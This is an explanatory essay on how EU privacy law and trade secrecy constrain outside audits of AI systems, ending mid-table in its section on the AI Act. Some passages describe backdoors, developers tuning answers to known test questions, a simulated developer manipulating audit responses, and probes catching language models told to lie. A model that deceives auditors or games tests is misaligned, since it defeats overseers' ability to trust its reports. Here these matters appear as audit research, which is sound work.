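# How privacy law and trade secrecy limit outside audits of AI systems

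## What outside auditors need to see

An audit of an AI system is a systematic check of the system, or of the organisation behind it, against a standard such as a statute, an industry norm or the developer's own claims about its product. An external auditor is anyone outside the developer who carries out such a check, whether hired by the developer, required by law or acting on their own initiative. Company insiders have access but also a conflict of interest, while outsiders without that conflict often cannot see enough to judge the risk (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*). How much outsiders can see depends partly on privacy law, which protects the people whose records pass through a system, and trade secret law, which protects the business that built it.

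Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The auditor must calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects members of one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool advances 20% of men and 12% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Employers published only nineteen such audits in the law's first six months, according to figures in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

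To do the arithmetic, the auditor needs a record of past decisions and the group each applicant belongs to. Employers often don't know an applicant's group, and the city's rules forbid the auditor to guess it, so an applicant who never stated a race or sex is left out of that part of the analysis. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an employer may therefore hold thousands of records and still have too few usable ones for a statistically significant result. The auditor may then use test data, such as invented applications, but someone has to run the tool on it, so the auditor also needs the model.

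An impact ratio also doesn't show whether the tool makes more mistakes about one group than another. To find that out, an auditor needs data on outcomes. When the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, its reporters compared the predictions with what defendants later did and found that error rates differed by race. The company behind COMPAS and several academics disputed the analysis. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) attributes such disputes largely to auditors' poor access. This probably overstates the role of access, since part of the COMPAS dispute was over which measure of fairness to use, which more data can't settle. Outcome data is even scarcer in hiring, because an employer can see how the people it hired performed but not how the people it rejected would have.

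To answer the hiring question fully, an auditor therefore needs the model, the past decisions, the outcomes and the applicants' group membership. Different parties may hold each of these, and which of them will hand anything over depends on the auditor's legal position.

### Who audits, and who decides what they see

An auditor hired by the company works under a contract that sets the audit's scope. The company can grant deep access, but it can also limit it. In 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate a hacking incident but did not let them query the main model involved. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, warn of "audit washing", in which a paid auditor caters to the client and the public gets a reassuring report of little value.

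A law that requires an audit sometimes also specifies what the audit must measure, but the company usually still chooses and pays the auditor. Local Law 144 works this way. Its rules define the ratios in some detail, but they do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. The EU's AI Act is less strict in one respect, because it lets providers of some high-risk systems carry out the required assessment themselves, though an outside body must assess others.

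Regulators can compel disclosure within the limits of their statutes. A data protection authority, the public body that enforces privacy law in an EU country, has broad powers to test whether a company complies. Zaccour and colleagues observe that these authorities may lack the resources for a technical audit and typically choose other forms of investigation. EU law also limits regulators' powers by requiring that any handling of personal data be necessary and proportionate.

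Independent researchers, journalists and non-profit groups have no contract with the company and, in most cases, no legal power to compel access. Hartmann and colleagues note that these auditors depend on the access a company chooses to give, which sometimes covers only documents. Many work around the company by collecting public pages automatically or running fake accounts that imitate users. Others ask the people affected for their own records. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes a Spanish non-profit whose staff telephoned women whom an algorithm had scored for their risk of gender-based violence. The score determined what police and legal help the women received.

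These methods work much better on social media and search engines, which anyone can use, than on hiring tools that only employers can access. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) gives this as the reason outside audits of hiring and policing are much rarer than audits of online platforms. Discrimination in hiring is no less serious than harms on online platforms, but the companies that hold the hiring data have no duty to share them.

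### Levels of access

"Access" can mean very different things. The most widely used terms for describing it come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024).

An auditor with **black-box access** can only send the system inputs and read its outputs. This is enough to run a standard test, try to get a chatbot to bypass its safeguards, or give a hiring model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. It is poor at finding faults that nobody thought to test for, such as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave only when a particular input appears. The auditor also cannot tell whether a harmless answer came from the model or from a filter placed around it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

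**White-box access** lets an auditor examine a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer), and train the model further. The auditor can then search for failures far more efficiently, by calculating which small change to an input would push the model towards a bad output instead of trying inputs more or less blindly. Further training on a few examples can show whether a dangerous ability remains after the developer tried to remove it.

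Internal access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which queries rarely can. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. An auditor could read thousands of conversations and find no flattery, but the next one might still contain it. If a classifier cannot predict from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the auditor has much better grounds for saying that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics. A successful prediction would not prove that the model does adjust them, since a model can encode a user's politics without using that information in its answers.

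Grey-box access covers the range between these two. The developer reveals some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each word it produced. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any internal test on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights.

**Outside-the-box access** covers the information around the model: its training data, source code, documentation, internal test results and details of how people use it. It is separate from the other levels because an auditor may have all the weights without knowing what the developer trained them on. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Auditors can learn from documents that the people who rated a model's answers came from one narrow group, or that the developer's staff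 found a problem and how the company responded. For the hiring question, this access also includes the past decisions and outcomes.

People disagree about how much of this an auditor needs. Cen and Alur argue that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it yields evidence about the system actually in use. Training data alone cannot provide that evidence, since developers can train many models on the same data, and those models may differ in accuracy and fairness. A description of the training procedure has the same limitation, although it can expose a bad decision early. Around 2017, one formula behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company did not detect until 2019 that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation.

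Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful, but they argue that a weak audit can be worse than none if it persuades the public or a regulator to trust a system on false grounds. They wrote that, based on public information as of January 2024, outside audits of the leading AI systems had relied on black-box access with at most limited documentation. They attribute this to developers' incentives, because an auditor with more access might leak something valuable, or might find poor performance and careless risk management that would expose the company to legal claims.

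The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, because Cen and Alur accept that auditors cannot learn anything about a developer's intentions or working practices from queries. The papers disagree mainly about how far an auditor can trust the answers. Cen and Alur write that the results of a black-box audit are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the auditor queries the same system the public uses and the developer has not tampered with the answers.

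### The legal terms

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Trade secrets, which other laws cover, are information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

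In the hiring case, the applications, the decisions about them and any record of an applicant's race or sex are all personal data. The employer is normally the controller, and a software company that runs the tool for it is normally a processor. The software company will probably regard the weights and the training procedure as its trade secrets. Cen and Alur call the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product. Privacy law therefore mostly affects outside-the-box access, while trade secrecy mostly affects white-box access. The two overlap, since training data can be both personal and commercially secret.

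Some laws that require audits or risk assessments also protect companies' confidential information. California's consumer privacy act requires certain businesses to submit risk assessments, but that requirement does not oblige them to divulge trade secrets. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, with confidentiality and professional secrecy for what the auditors learn.

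### Whether one kind of access can replace another

If a company refuses to open its model, an auditor might hope to compensate with more queries or computing power. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) test experimentally whether this works. Two years earlier, Cen had argued for black-box access as the minimum.

Their method replaces the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network that they train to perform one audit task. They varied the probe's size, the number of queries it gets and how much of the audited model it can see. They ran every combination 64 times and looked for combinations that produced equally good audits. If a probe with little access and many queries does as well as one with deep access and few queries, access and queries can substitute for each other.

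| Task for the probe | Models under audit | Queries | Size of probe (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a manipulated answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect a lie | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | about 1,200 to 30,000 |

The fairness task is the closest to the hiring question. The quantity to estimate was the difference between the rates at which a classifier says yes to two groups:

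$$\Delta = \left|\,P(\text{yes} \mid \text{group 1}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{group 0})\,\right|$$

The researchers trained each classifier on artificial data and rewarded or penalised the gap during training, so that some classifiers were much more unequal than others. They then measured the probe's average error in estimating the gap in classifiers it had not seen. More queries cut this error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two rates, so an improvement of 0.10 is ten percentage points, which could easily decide whether a hiring tool looks fair. Deeper access adds little because the gap can be calculated from averages of the model's outputs. The outputs already contain what the auditor needs, and the main constraint is how many there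 are to average.

Manipulation gave the opposite result. Here a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's output for a similar input that leads to the opposite decision. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Probes given only the yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Adding the model's raw numerical score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the network layer nearest the output raised it by a further 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. More queries helped when the probe had more than the prediction to work with, but going beyond about 100 made little difference.

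Those gains bring the average to only about 0.69, although that average includes probes with far too little data to succeed. The result also depends on how skillfully the developer cheats. The simulated developer picked substitute inputs that the model was about as confident on as the original. When it used a cruder method and took the nearest input with the opposite answer, the model's raw score alone was enough for near-perfect detection.

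An auditor who estimates a fairness gap from a system's outputs trusts those outputs, and the second experiment suggests that an auditor who sees only yes-or-no decisions may be unable to check them. Unlimited queries alone therefore give a fairness auditor almost everything they need, but only if the company is honest.

For the third task, the probes had to spot lies by four openly available language models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Most of the lies were answers to simple true-or-false questions that a model had been told to get wrong, and the probes never saw those instructions. Access to one internal layer raised the average score by 0.13, and each further layer added at most 0.01. With 3,000 transcripts, the probes scored 0.90 without internal access and 0.98 with one layer. With one layer and only 100 transcripts, they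 scored 0.92. On kinds of lies absent from their training, even the probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the familiar kind. An auditor therefore can't count on internal access being enough to catch unfamiliar forms of deception.

Goyal and colleagues use "data" to mean the number of queries and "compute" to mean the size of the probe, so their fairness result does not show that personal data matter more than access. Their fairness test also gives the auditor suitable inputs and the group each one belongs to, because group membership is one of the numbers fed to the classifier. A real hiring auditor often has neither. Zaccour and colleagues found that anonymising or trimming the records an auditor receives can make the results unreliable. Goyal and colleagues leave training data and deployment logs to future work. Logs might well change the result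 on manipulation, since an auditor could compare a tool's recorded decisions with the answers the company supplied for the audit.

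## When the GDPR allows personal data to go to an auditor

The GDPR lets regulators audit companies and requires processors to accept audits by or for the controllers they work for, but it has no rule on independent audits of AI systems. It regulates any "processing" of personal data, including collecting, storing, reading and sending it, so a company must justify passing personal data to an independent auditor as it would any other use. The law also binds developers outside the EU when they offer a service to people inside it.

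Suppose a small, independent non-profit asks a chatbot's developer for 100,000 conversations with European users, to audit how often the chatbot gives false financial advice. No statute requires the audit, and the developer has not hired the auditor. The developer may be able to lawfully share the conversations, but the request can fail at several points.

### Whether the conversations are personal data

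The developer would probably start by removing account names and email addresses and giving each account a random code. If it keeps the list that links codes to accounts, the conversations are pseudonymised data, which can be traced to a person only with separately held information. They remain personal data for the developer because it can look up the codes. *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU Court of Justice decided in September 2025, governs whether they are also personal data for the auditor.

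The dispute followed the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors, according to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release on the ruling from the Court of Justice of the EU. The SRB asked these groups for comments and, according to the law firm Garrigues, sent 1,104 of them to the accounting firm Deloitte through a secure virtual server in June 2019. Each comment carried a code that only the SRB could match to a name. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte might receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces privacy law within EU institutions, agreed with them in 2020. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023, and the Court of Justice then set aside the lower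 court's judgment.

The Court held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. A chatbot user's messages would very likely relate to the user for the same reason. But the Court did not accept that pseudonymised data are personal data for everyone who holds them. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* explains that the answer depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (Chiara, 2025) calls this a relative approach, under which the same file can be personal data for the sender and not for the recipient. But if Deloitte could have undone the coding, or recognised authors by comparing the comments with other information, the comments would have been personal data for Deloitte too.

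This is of limited help to the auditor, because a chatbot conversation often identifies its author even without an account name. People paste in CVs, sign the letters they want corrected, and describe their employer, town and illness in one message. They also write about relatives and colleagues who have never used the chatbot. Replacing the account name with a code leaves all of these details in the text. Software can search for names and addresses, but across 100,000 conversations it will miss some, and an unusual combination of details can identify a person who isn't named. A cautious lawyer would therefore treat the conversations as personal data in the auditor's hands too.

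Even perfect coding would not end the developer's duties. A controller must tell people who will receive their data, and Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) reports that the Court judged this duty from the controller's viewpoint at the time of collection. The SRB therefore could not avoid it by arguing that Deloitte was unable to identify anyone. The GDPR lets a company name categories of recipients in its privacy notice, so a line about independent auditors and researchers would be enough. A developer whose notice mentions only service providers and public authorities has a problem with conversations it has already collected.

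The auditor might also ask for the model. Language models can memorise and reproduce parts of their training data, so a copy of the weights may contain personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and told regulators to decide case by case. According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries are both insignificant. The assessment must cover every means that people are reasonably likely to use, and regulators expect the developer to document its evidence.

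The standard for anonymity is hard to meet, but a developer that claims its model meets it loses a reason to refuse white-box access, because the GDPR does not restrict who receives the weights of an anonymous model. A developer that refuses by arguing that the weights contain personal data accepts that the GDPR applies to its own storage and use of the model. The developer can't consistently make both claims, though trade secrecy may still justify the refusal.

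### The lawful basis

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six lawful bases, and every use of personal data needs at least one. Two of them, performing a contract with the person and protecting someone's life, rarely fit an audit, so the developer usually needs one of the other four to send the conversations. If the conversations are personal data in the auditor's hands, the auditor needs its own basis for studying them.

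Consent is often the least practical choice, though it looks like the safest. It must be specific, informed and freely given, and users can withdraw it at any time. The developer would have to contact many more than 100,000 people to obtain 100,000 conversations, and those who agreed might differ from those who didn't. Someone who has asked a chatbot about hiding debts from a spouse is less likely to agree than someone who has asked for a savings plan, and the first conversation may matter more to the audit. Users also can't consent for other people mentioned in their messages.

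A legal obligation can justify sending personal data to an auditor only if EU or member state law imposes it on the developer. A duty under a contract or a foreign statute does not count. A developer could not, for example, cite New York's hiring-audit law as its legal obligation to send European applicants' records to an auditor.

The public task basis covers work in the public interest or the exercise of official authority, and EU or national law must also assign the task. A regulator can usually rely on this basis, and a public university can in some countries. The non-profit probably can't unless a law assigns it the task, even if its audit would be useful.

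That leaves legitimate interests, the most flexible basis and the one most likely to support this request. It has a three-part test:

1. Someone must have a legitimate interest in the processing. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. It may belong to the controller or to a third party, so the developer can rely on the auditor's interest as well as its own.
2. The processing must be necessary for that interest. If a less intrusive method would achieve the same result, the request fails.
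3. The rights and interests of the people concerned must not override the interest. Relevant factors include what users could reasonably expect, how sensitive the data are and what safeguards protect them.

The auditor should pass the first part easily, since finding out whether a widely used product misleads people about money is a lawful and specific aim. Necessity is harder to show, because the developer could reply that the auditor can send the chatbot thousands of invented questions instead. But that would not show how often real users receive false advice, which depends on what they ask and how they phrase it. An auditor who wants to measure that rate has a good case for obtaining real conversations. The developer might still offer to run the auditor's software on its own servers, and the auditor would then have to explain why that is not enough.

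The balancing test is the least predictable part. Many users treat a chatbot as a confidant and don't expect a stranger to read what they wrote, which weighs against sharing the conversations. In favor of sharing, the auditor will make no decisions about individual users, and the developer can remove identifiers, restrict who reads the text and set a deletion date. Users also have a right to object, and the developer must give them a workable way to do so before sharing the data. Many of the conversations will contain special category data, such as details of health or religion, which the developer can share only if a further legal exception applies in addition to legitimate interests.

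In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB accepted that legitimate interests can be a basis for developing and deploying AI models. Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues write in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that companies welcomed the confirmation but had hoped for practical solutions, and that the opinion only partly provides them. A developer that trains on its users' conversations under this basis has already concluded that its commercial interest in better models outweighs its users' interest in keeping those conversations out of training. It is hard to see why an interest in checking the same models should weigh less. The developer can fairly answer that training keeps the data in-house, while an audit gives a copy to an outsider whose security may be worse. But that objection is about safeguards, which the auditor can improve.

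### Using the data for a new purpose

Users gave their messages to the developer to get answers. Under Article 5(1)(b), a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 6(4) lists the factors for judging compatibility when the company relies on neither consent nor a law: the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

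The case for allowing an audit of the chatbot's answers is fairly strong, because checking whether a service works is close to providing it, and most privacy notices already list improving and securing the product among their purposes. The sensitivity of the conversations weakens the case, though strong safeguards help. The case would be weaker if the auditor wanted to use the same file to study the users, for example to learn which kinds of people ask for help with tax evasion. That purpose is further from the original one and could do users more harm.

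The GDPR makes it easier to reuse personal data for scientific research. Article 5(1)(b) treats further use for research as compatible with the original purpose if the researcher meets the safeguards in Article 89. These safeguards centre on data minimisation and can include pseudonymisation. Researchers who can do the work with data that no longer identify anyone must do so. National law may also limit some of people's rights, such as the right to object, where those rights would seriously impair the research.

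It is less clear who qualifies as a researcher. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) points out that no EU law currently defines research in its binding provisions. The GDPR's preamble calls for a broad reading that includes applied and privately funded research. A university team that publishes its method and tests a general hypothesis about chatbots would almost certainly qualify. A consultancy that certifies one product for one client probably would not, even if it used the same statistics. The non-profit is somewhere between them, and a published protocol, ethical review and open results would strengthen its claim. The GDPR separately tells member states to make exemptions for journalism, but these differ from country to country.

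Even when a new purpose is compatible with the original one, a developer must tell the people concerned before using their data for it. If the developer collected the data directly from them, the GDPR makes no exception for research or excessive effort. But an auditor who receives the data from the developer does not have to contact each person if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

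### How much data, and who is responsible for them

If the request has passed so far, the developer can still ask why the auditor needs 100,000 conversations. Under the principle of data minimisation, personal data must be limited to what is necessary for the purpose, and the necessary number depends on how rare the fault is. If it occurs in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains no case at all is

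$$P(\text{no case}) = (1-p)^n$$

If a fault occurs once in 1,000 conversations, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing it, and a sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance. A few thousand conversations are therefore enough to show that the fault exists, but measuring its rate takes far more. A sample of 10,000 would contain about ten cases, and the estimated rate could easily be wrong by 60% in either direction. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 cases, with an error of roughly 20%. The auditor can defend the larger sample if the audit has to measure how often a rare fault occurs, but not if it only has to show that the fault exists. The developer could also offer only the conversations that mention money, but the auditor would then depend on the developer's filter to catch every relevant one.

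The parties also have to establish whether the auditor is a processor or a controller. An auditor who handles data only on the developer's instructions is a processor. This is legally convenient because the developer's own lawful basis covers the work and a standard contract sets the terms. But it also gives the developer control over what the auditor does with the data, which an independent audit is meant to avoid. An auditor who decides what to investigate and how to use the findings is a controller, even if the contract says otherwise. The EDPB's guidance on the two roles treats an accounting firm that audits a company's books without detailed instructions as a controller. Our non-profit would be one too. It would have to secure the data, answer requests from users it can identify and face fines for its own mistakes, which would be a heavy burden for a small organisation.

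Before high-risk processing begins, the controller must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of why the processing is necessary, what could go wrong and how to prevent it. Large-scale use of special category data triggers this duty, so 100,000 unfiltered conversations probably would too. The duty delays projects more often than it ends them. If the assessment finds a high risk that the controller can't reduce, the controller must consult the data protection authority, which has eight weeks to respond and can take six more in complex cases.

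An auditor's location can prevent an audit, because personal data may leave the EU only under specific conditions. Letting someone outside the EU view files on a European server counts as a transfer. The European Commission has decided that some countries protect personal data adequately. For the United States, the 2023 arrangement covers only organisations that sign up to it and fall under the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation, which excludes most universities and non-profits. They can use standard contract terms approved by the Commission, but the exporter must check whether US law would let the recipient comply with those terms. *EDPS v SRB* did not settle whether the transfer rules apply when the recipient cannot identify anyone, because the case was about the duty to inform.

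### When a statute requires the audit

EU or national law that obliges a developer to give data to an auditor changes several of these answers.

| Question | Audit that no law requires | Audit that EU or national law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Are the data personal for the auditor? | Depends on whether the auditor can identify people | Same test |
| What is the developer's lawful basis? | Usually legitimate interests | Legal obligation |
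| Can users object to the disclosure? | Yes | No |
| Is the new purpose allowed? | Only if compatible, or if the work is research | Yes, if the law is a proportionate way to reach a recognised public aim |
| Must the auditor inform users? | Yes, unless the effort is disproportionate | No, if the law expressly provides for the disclosure and protects users |
| Who assesses the impact? | The controller, where the risk is high | Sometimes the legislator has already done so |
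| Do minimisation and transfer rules apply? | Yes | Yes |

The main benefit of a legal obligation is that the developer no longer has to weigh its users' interests against the auditor's, because the legislature has done so. But the statute has to require the disclosure, not only the audit. If a law orders an annual audit without saying what the auditor must see, a developer can argue that it could comply without sending any conversations, and the obligation then no longer justifies sending them. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, entitles the outside bodies that will assess some high-risk systems to full access to training, validation and testing data where relevant, limited to what they need for the task. The Digital Services Act provides a separate route to data for researchers who study large platforms.

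### What the law forbids and what companies avoid

The GDPR clearly prohibits some disclosures, whatever the auditor promises. A developer may not send personal data without a lawful basis, share special category data without an exception, send a complete archive when a sample would be enough, or transfer personal data outside the EU without a transfer mechanism.

The request for 100,000 conversations is not in that group. A developer that updated its privacy notice, filtered the text, documented its balancing test and signed a strict agreement would have a respectable legal case, at least for conversations without special category data. But it could not be certain of winning, because necessity, compatibility and the balance of interests all depend on judgement, and a regulator or court may disagree with the developer's judgement years later.

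A company that discloses personal data to an auditor in breach of the GDPR's basic principles, including lawful basis and purpose limitation, or of its transfer rules can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover therefore risks a fine of up to €400 million, and users can also claim compensation. Refusing the auditor carries no fine, because the GDPR permits disclosure to an auditor acting on its own initiative but does not require it. A company lawyer can therefore sensibly advise refusal even when disclosure would probably be lawful. When a company says "the GDPR doesn't allow it", it would often be more accurate to say that disclosure would expose the company to legal risk for little gain.

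When a company refuses on these grounds, it helps to ask which step fails. The company can fix an outdated privacy notice or a missing transfer agreement for the next audit. If the problem is the balancing test, the auditor can ask which safeguard would change the result.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes are not yet law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks between the institutions can't start until the European Parliament has a position too. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that Parliament was due to reach one in February 2027. That date may slip. *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 notice from the Swedish business federation Svenskt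 Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's talks have paused because of a split within the EPP, Parliament's largest group.

The Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify anyone from it. The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026, arguing in a joint opinion that a definition should state "what personal data is, instead of what it is not" (quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*). The Council sided with them, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that its October position keeps the existing definition.

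The Council would add an article on pseudonymisation instead of a new definition. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June 2026 note for national delegations, describes the article as writing the main elements of *EDPS v SRB* into the GDPR. The EDPB would also have to issue an opinion on how to apply pseudonymisation and anonymisation. The article would change little for our auditor because the ruling is already binding. The opinion would not be directly binding, but it could matter more if it specified how thoroughly developers must clean free text before a recipient can treat it as anonymous.

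The Council's position includes a new Article 88bis on AI and legitimate interests, one of the GDPR's lawful bases for using personal data. Its effect is disputed. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by an Austrian privacy campaign group, says the text would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful. But according to Rudl, legitimate interests under Article 6 would remain the legal basis, and people would keep their right to object. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a Brussels think tank's report on the Commission's version, says the change would be a real gain in legal certainty but warns that other parts of the package could bring uncertainty back.

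None of these accounts mentions auditors. The June note refers to a legitimate interest "of the controller" in developing and deploying AI. That wording fits a developer commissioning a check of its own model better than a non-profit seeking to examine someone else's. If the final law keeps that approach, a company could rely on an explicit provision to train on users' conversations, but an independent auditor would still have to rely on the general test to read them.

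The research provisions could help auditors most. The June note lists a common definition of scientific research, a rule that further use of data for research is compatible with the original purpose without additional requirements, and an exemption from the duty to inform people about that use. The exemption would solve the problem of conversations collected under an old privacy notice, but only for auditors who count as researchers.

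Parliament is divided over who that should be. The Commission's definition covers work that adds to scientific knowledge or applies existing knowledge "in novel ways", provided it aims to benefit society and follows ethical standards. The work may also serve a commercial interest. Wyber describes some amendments that would state that testing and validating AI systems can be research, and others that would exclude developing, training or optimising AI. Marina Kaljurand, one of the two members leading the file, would drop the sentence on commercial interests and limit research to autonomous work in the public interest. Her version might cover the non-profit but exclude a commercial audit firm.

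Routine audits could fall outside the Commission's wording, because an auditor who repeats last year's test on this year's model does not apply anything in a novel way. Science Europe, an association of research funders and institutes, asks legislators in its November 2026 *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* to cover reproducibility research, which repeats earlier studies to see whether the results hold. That amendment would give repeated audits a much stronger case for being covered.

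The remaining changes would mostly reduce paperwork. The June note describes a common template for impact assessments and a single EU list of high-risk processing in place of 27 national ones. An auditor working in several countries would no longer have to check each country's list. The note's summary of the GDPR changes includes nothing on transfers, and an American university would still need the same contract terms before reading the conversations.

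## Testing for discrimination without data on protected groups

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gives less to students who live with their parents, and some students register a false address to get more. To decide whom to investigate, the agency used a risk profile with three factors: type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2025) uses a simplified version of this case to show why a bias test needs sensitive data. None of the factors is ethnicity, but each may correlate with it, and a combination can single out an ethnic group even when no factor does so alone. To find out whether the profile does this, an auditor has to compare the factors with the students' actual ethnicity.

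The auditors of the real profile had no data on protected groups, so they tested for bias against groups that discrimination law does not protect. They could not use published figures on ethnicity by postal code instead, because those figures describe everyone in an area and not the students who receive grants. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, later supplied aggregate figures on the students' migration background. These showed that DUO had selected students with a non-European background disproportionately often.

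### What Article 9 prohibits

Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data, which includes anything that reveals a person's race or ethnicity, politics, religion, philosophical beliefs or union membership. It also includes genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. EU discrimination directives protect six characteristics. Four of them are on this list (ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability and sexual orientation), but sex and age are not. An auditor can therefore usually test a hiring tool for bias against women under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but needs an exception to test it for bias against Muslims.

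Article 9(2) lists the exceptions. In a 2023 paper, van Bekkum and the legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius go through the relevant ones and find little that an AI audit can use. The paper is reprinted in van Bekkum's doctoral thesis, *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Explicit consent must be freely given, and the EDPB doubts that job applicants and employees can refuse an employer without fearing the consequences. The two authors suggest that an employer could fill the post first and then ask the rejected applicants for consent. But a bias test also needs data on the successful applicants, who by then are employees. A non-profit that recruits its own volunteers has no power over them, so their consent is more likely to be valid, but volunteers may not be typical of applicants.

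The exception for employment and social security law applies only where EU law, national law or a collective agreement authorises the processing, and the authors knew of no such law for AI audits. The exception for legal claims covers actual or imminent proceedings. An expert witness in a discrimination case could probably use it, but a company can't collect ethnicity data just in case someone sues it later.

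The exceptions for substantial public interest and for research also depend on EU or national law. The authors knew of only one member state that had used the public interest exception for this purpose, the United Kingdom, which has since left the EU. They found similar rules in six other places outside the EU, including Ghana and South Africa.

Their conclusion about research is probably too sweeping for academic auditors. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, for example, allows research on special category data without consent if the research requires it and the researcher's interests considerably outweigh those of the people concerned. A university team may therefore have an option that a commercial audit firm lacks, although it would still need a lawful basis and a company willing to share the data.

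### The AI Act's permission to look for bias

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, supplied the missing EU law on public interest grounds. Its original Article 10(5) applied to high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring, education and policing. It let the provider of such a system "exceptionally" process special category data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider had to meet six conditions:

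1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The provider puts technical limits on re-use and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
3. It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
4. It does not transmit or transfer the data to other parties or let them have access.
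5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

Van Bekkum found two large gaps in this permission. It covered only bias in the training, validation and testing data, although bias can also come from an algorithm's design or the setting in which people use it. It also left out deployers, the organisations that use a system. An employer that rented a hiring tool could not rely on the permission to check how the tool treated its own applicants.

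In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that Breeze, a Dutch dating app, could and must change its algorithm to prevent discrimination. But dating apps are not high-risk systems under the AI Act, so Breeze could not have used the Act's permission to collect the data it needed.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 10(5) with a broader permission in a new Article 4a. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* confirms that the regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026. The regulation is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR.

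| Who may process special category data to find bias? | Original Article 10(5) | Article 4a |
|---|---|---|
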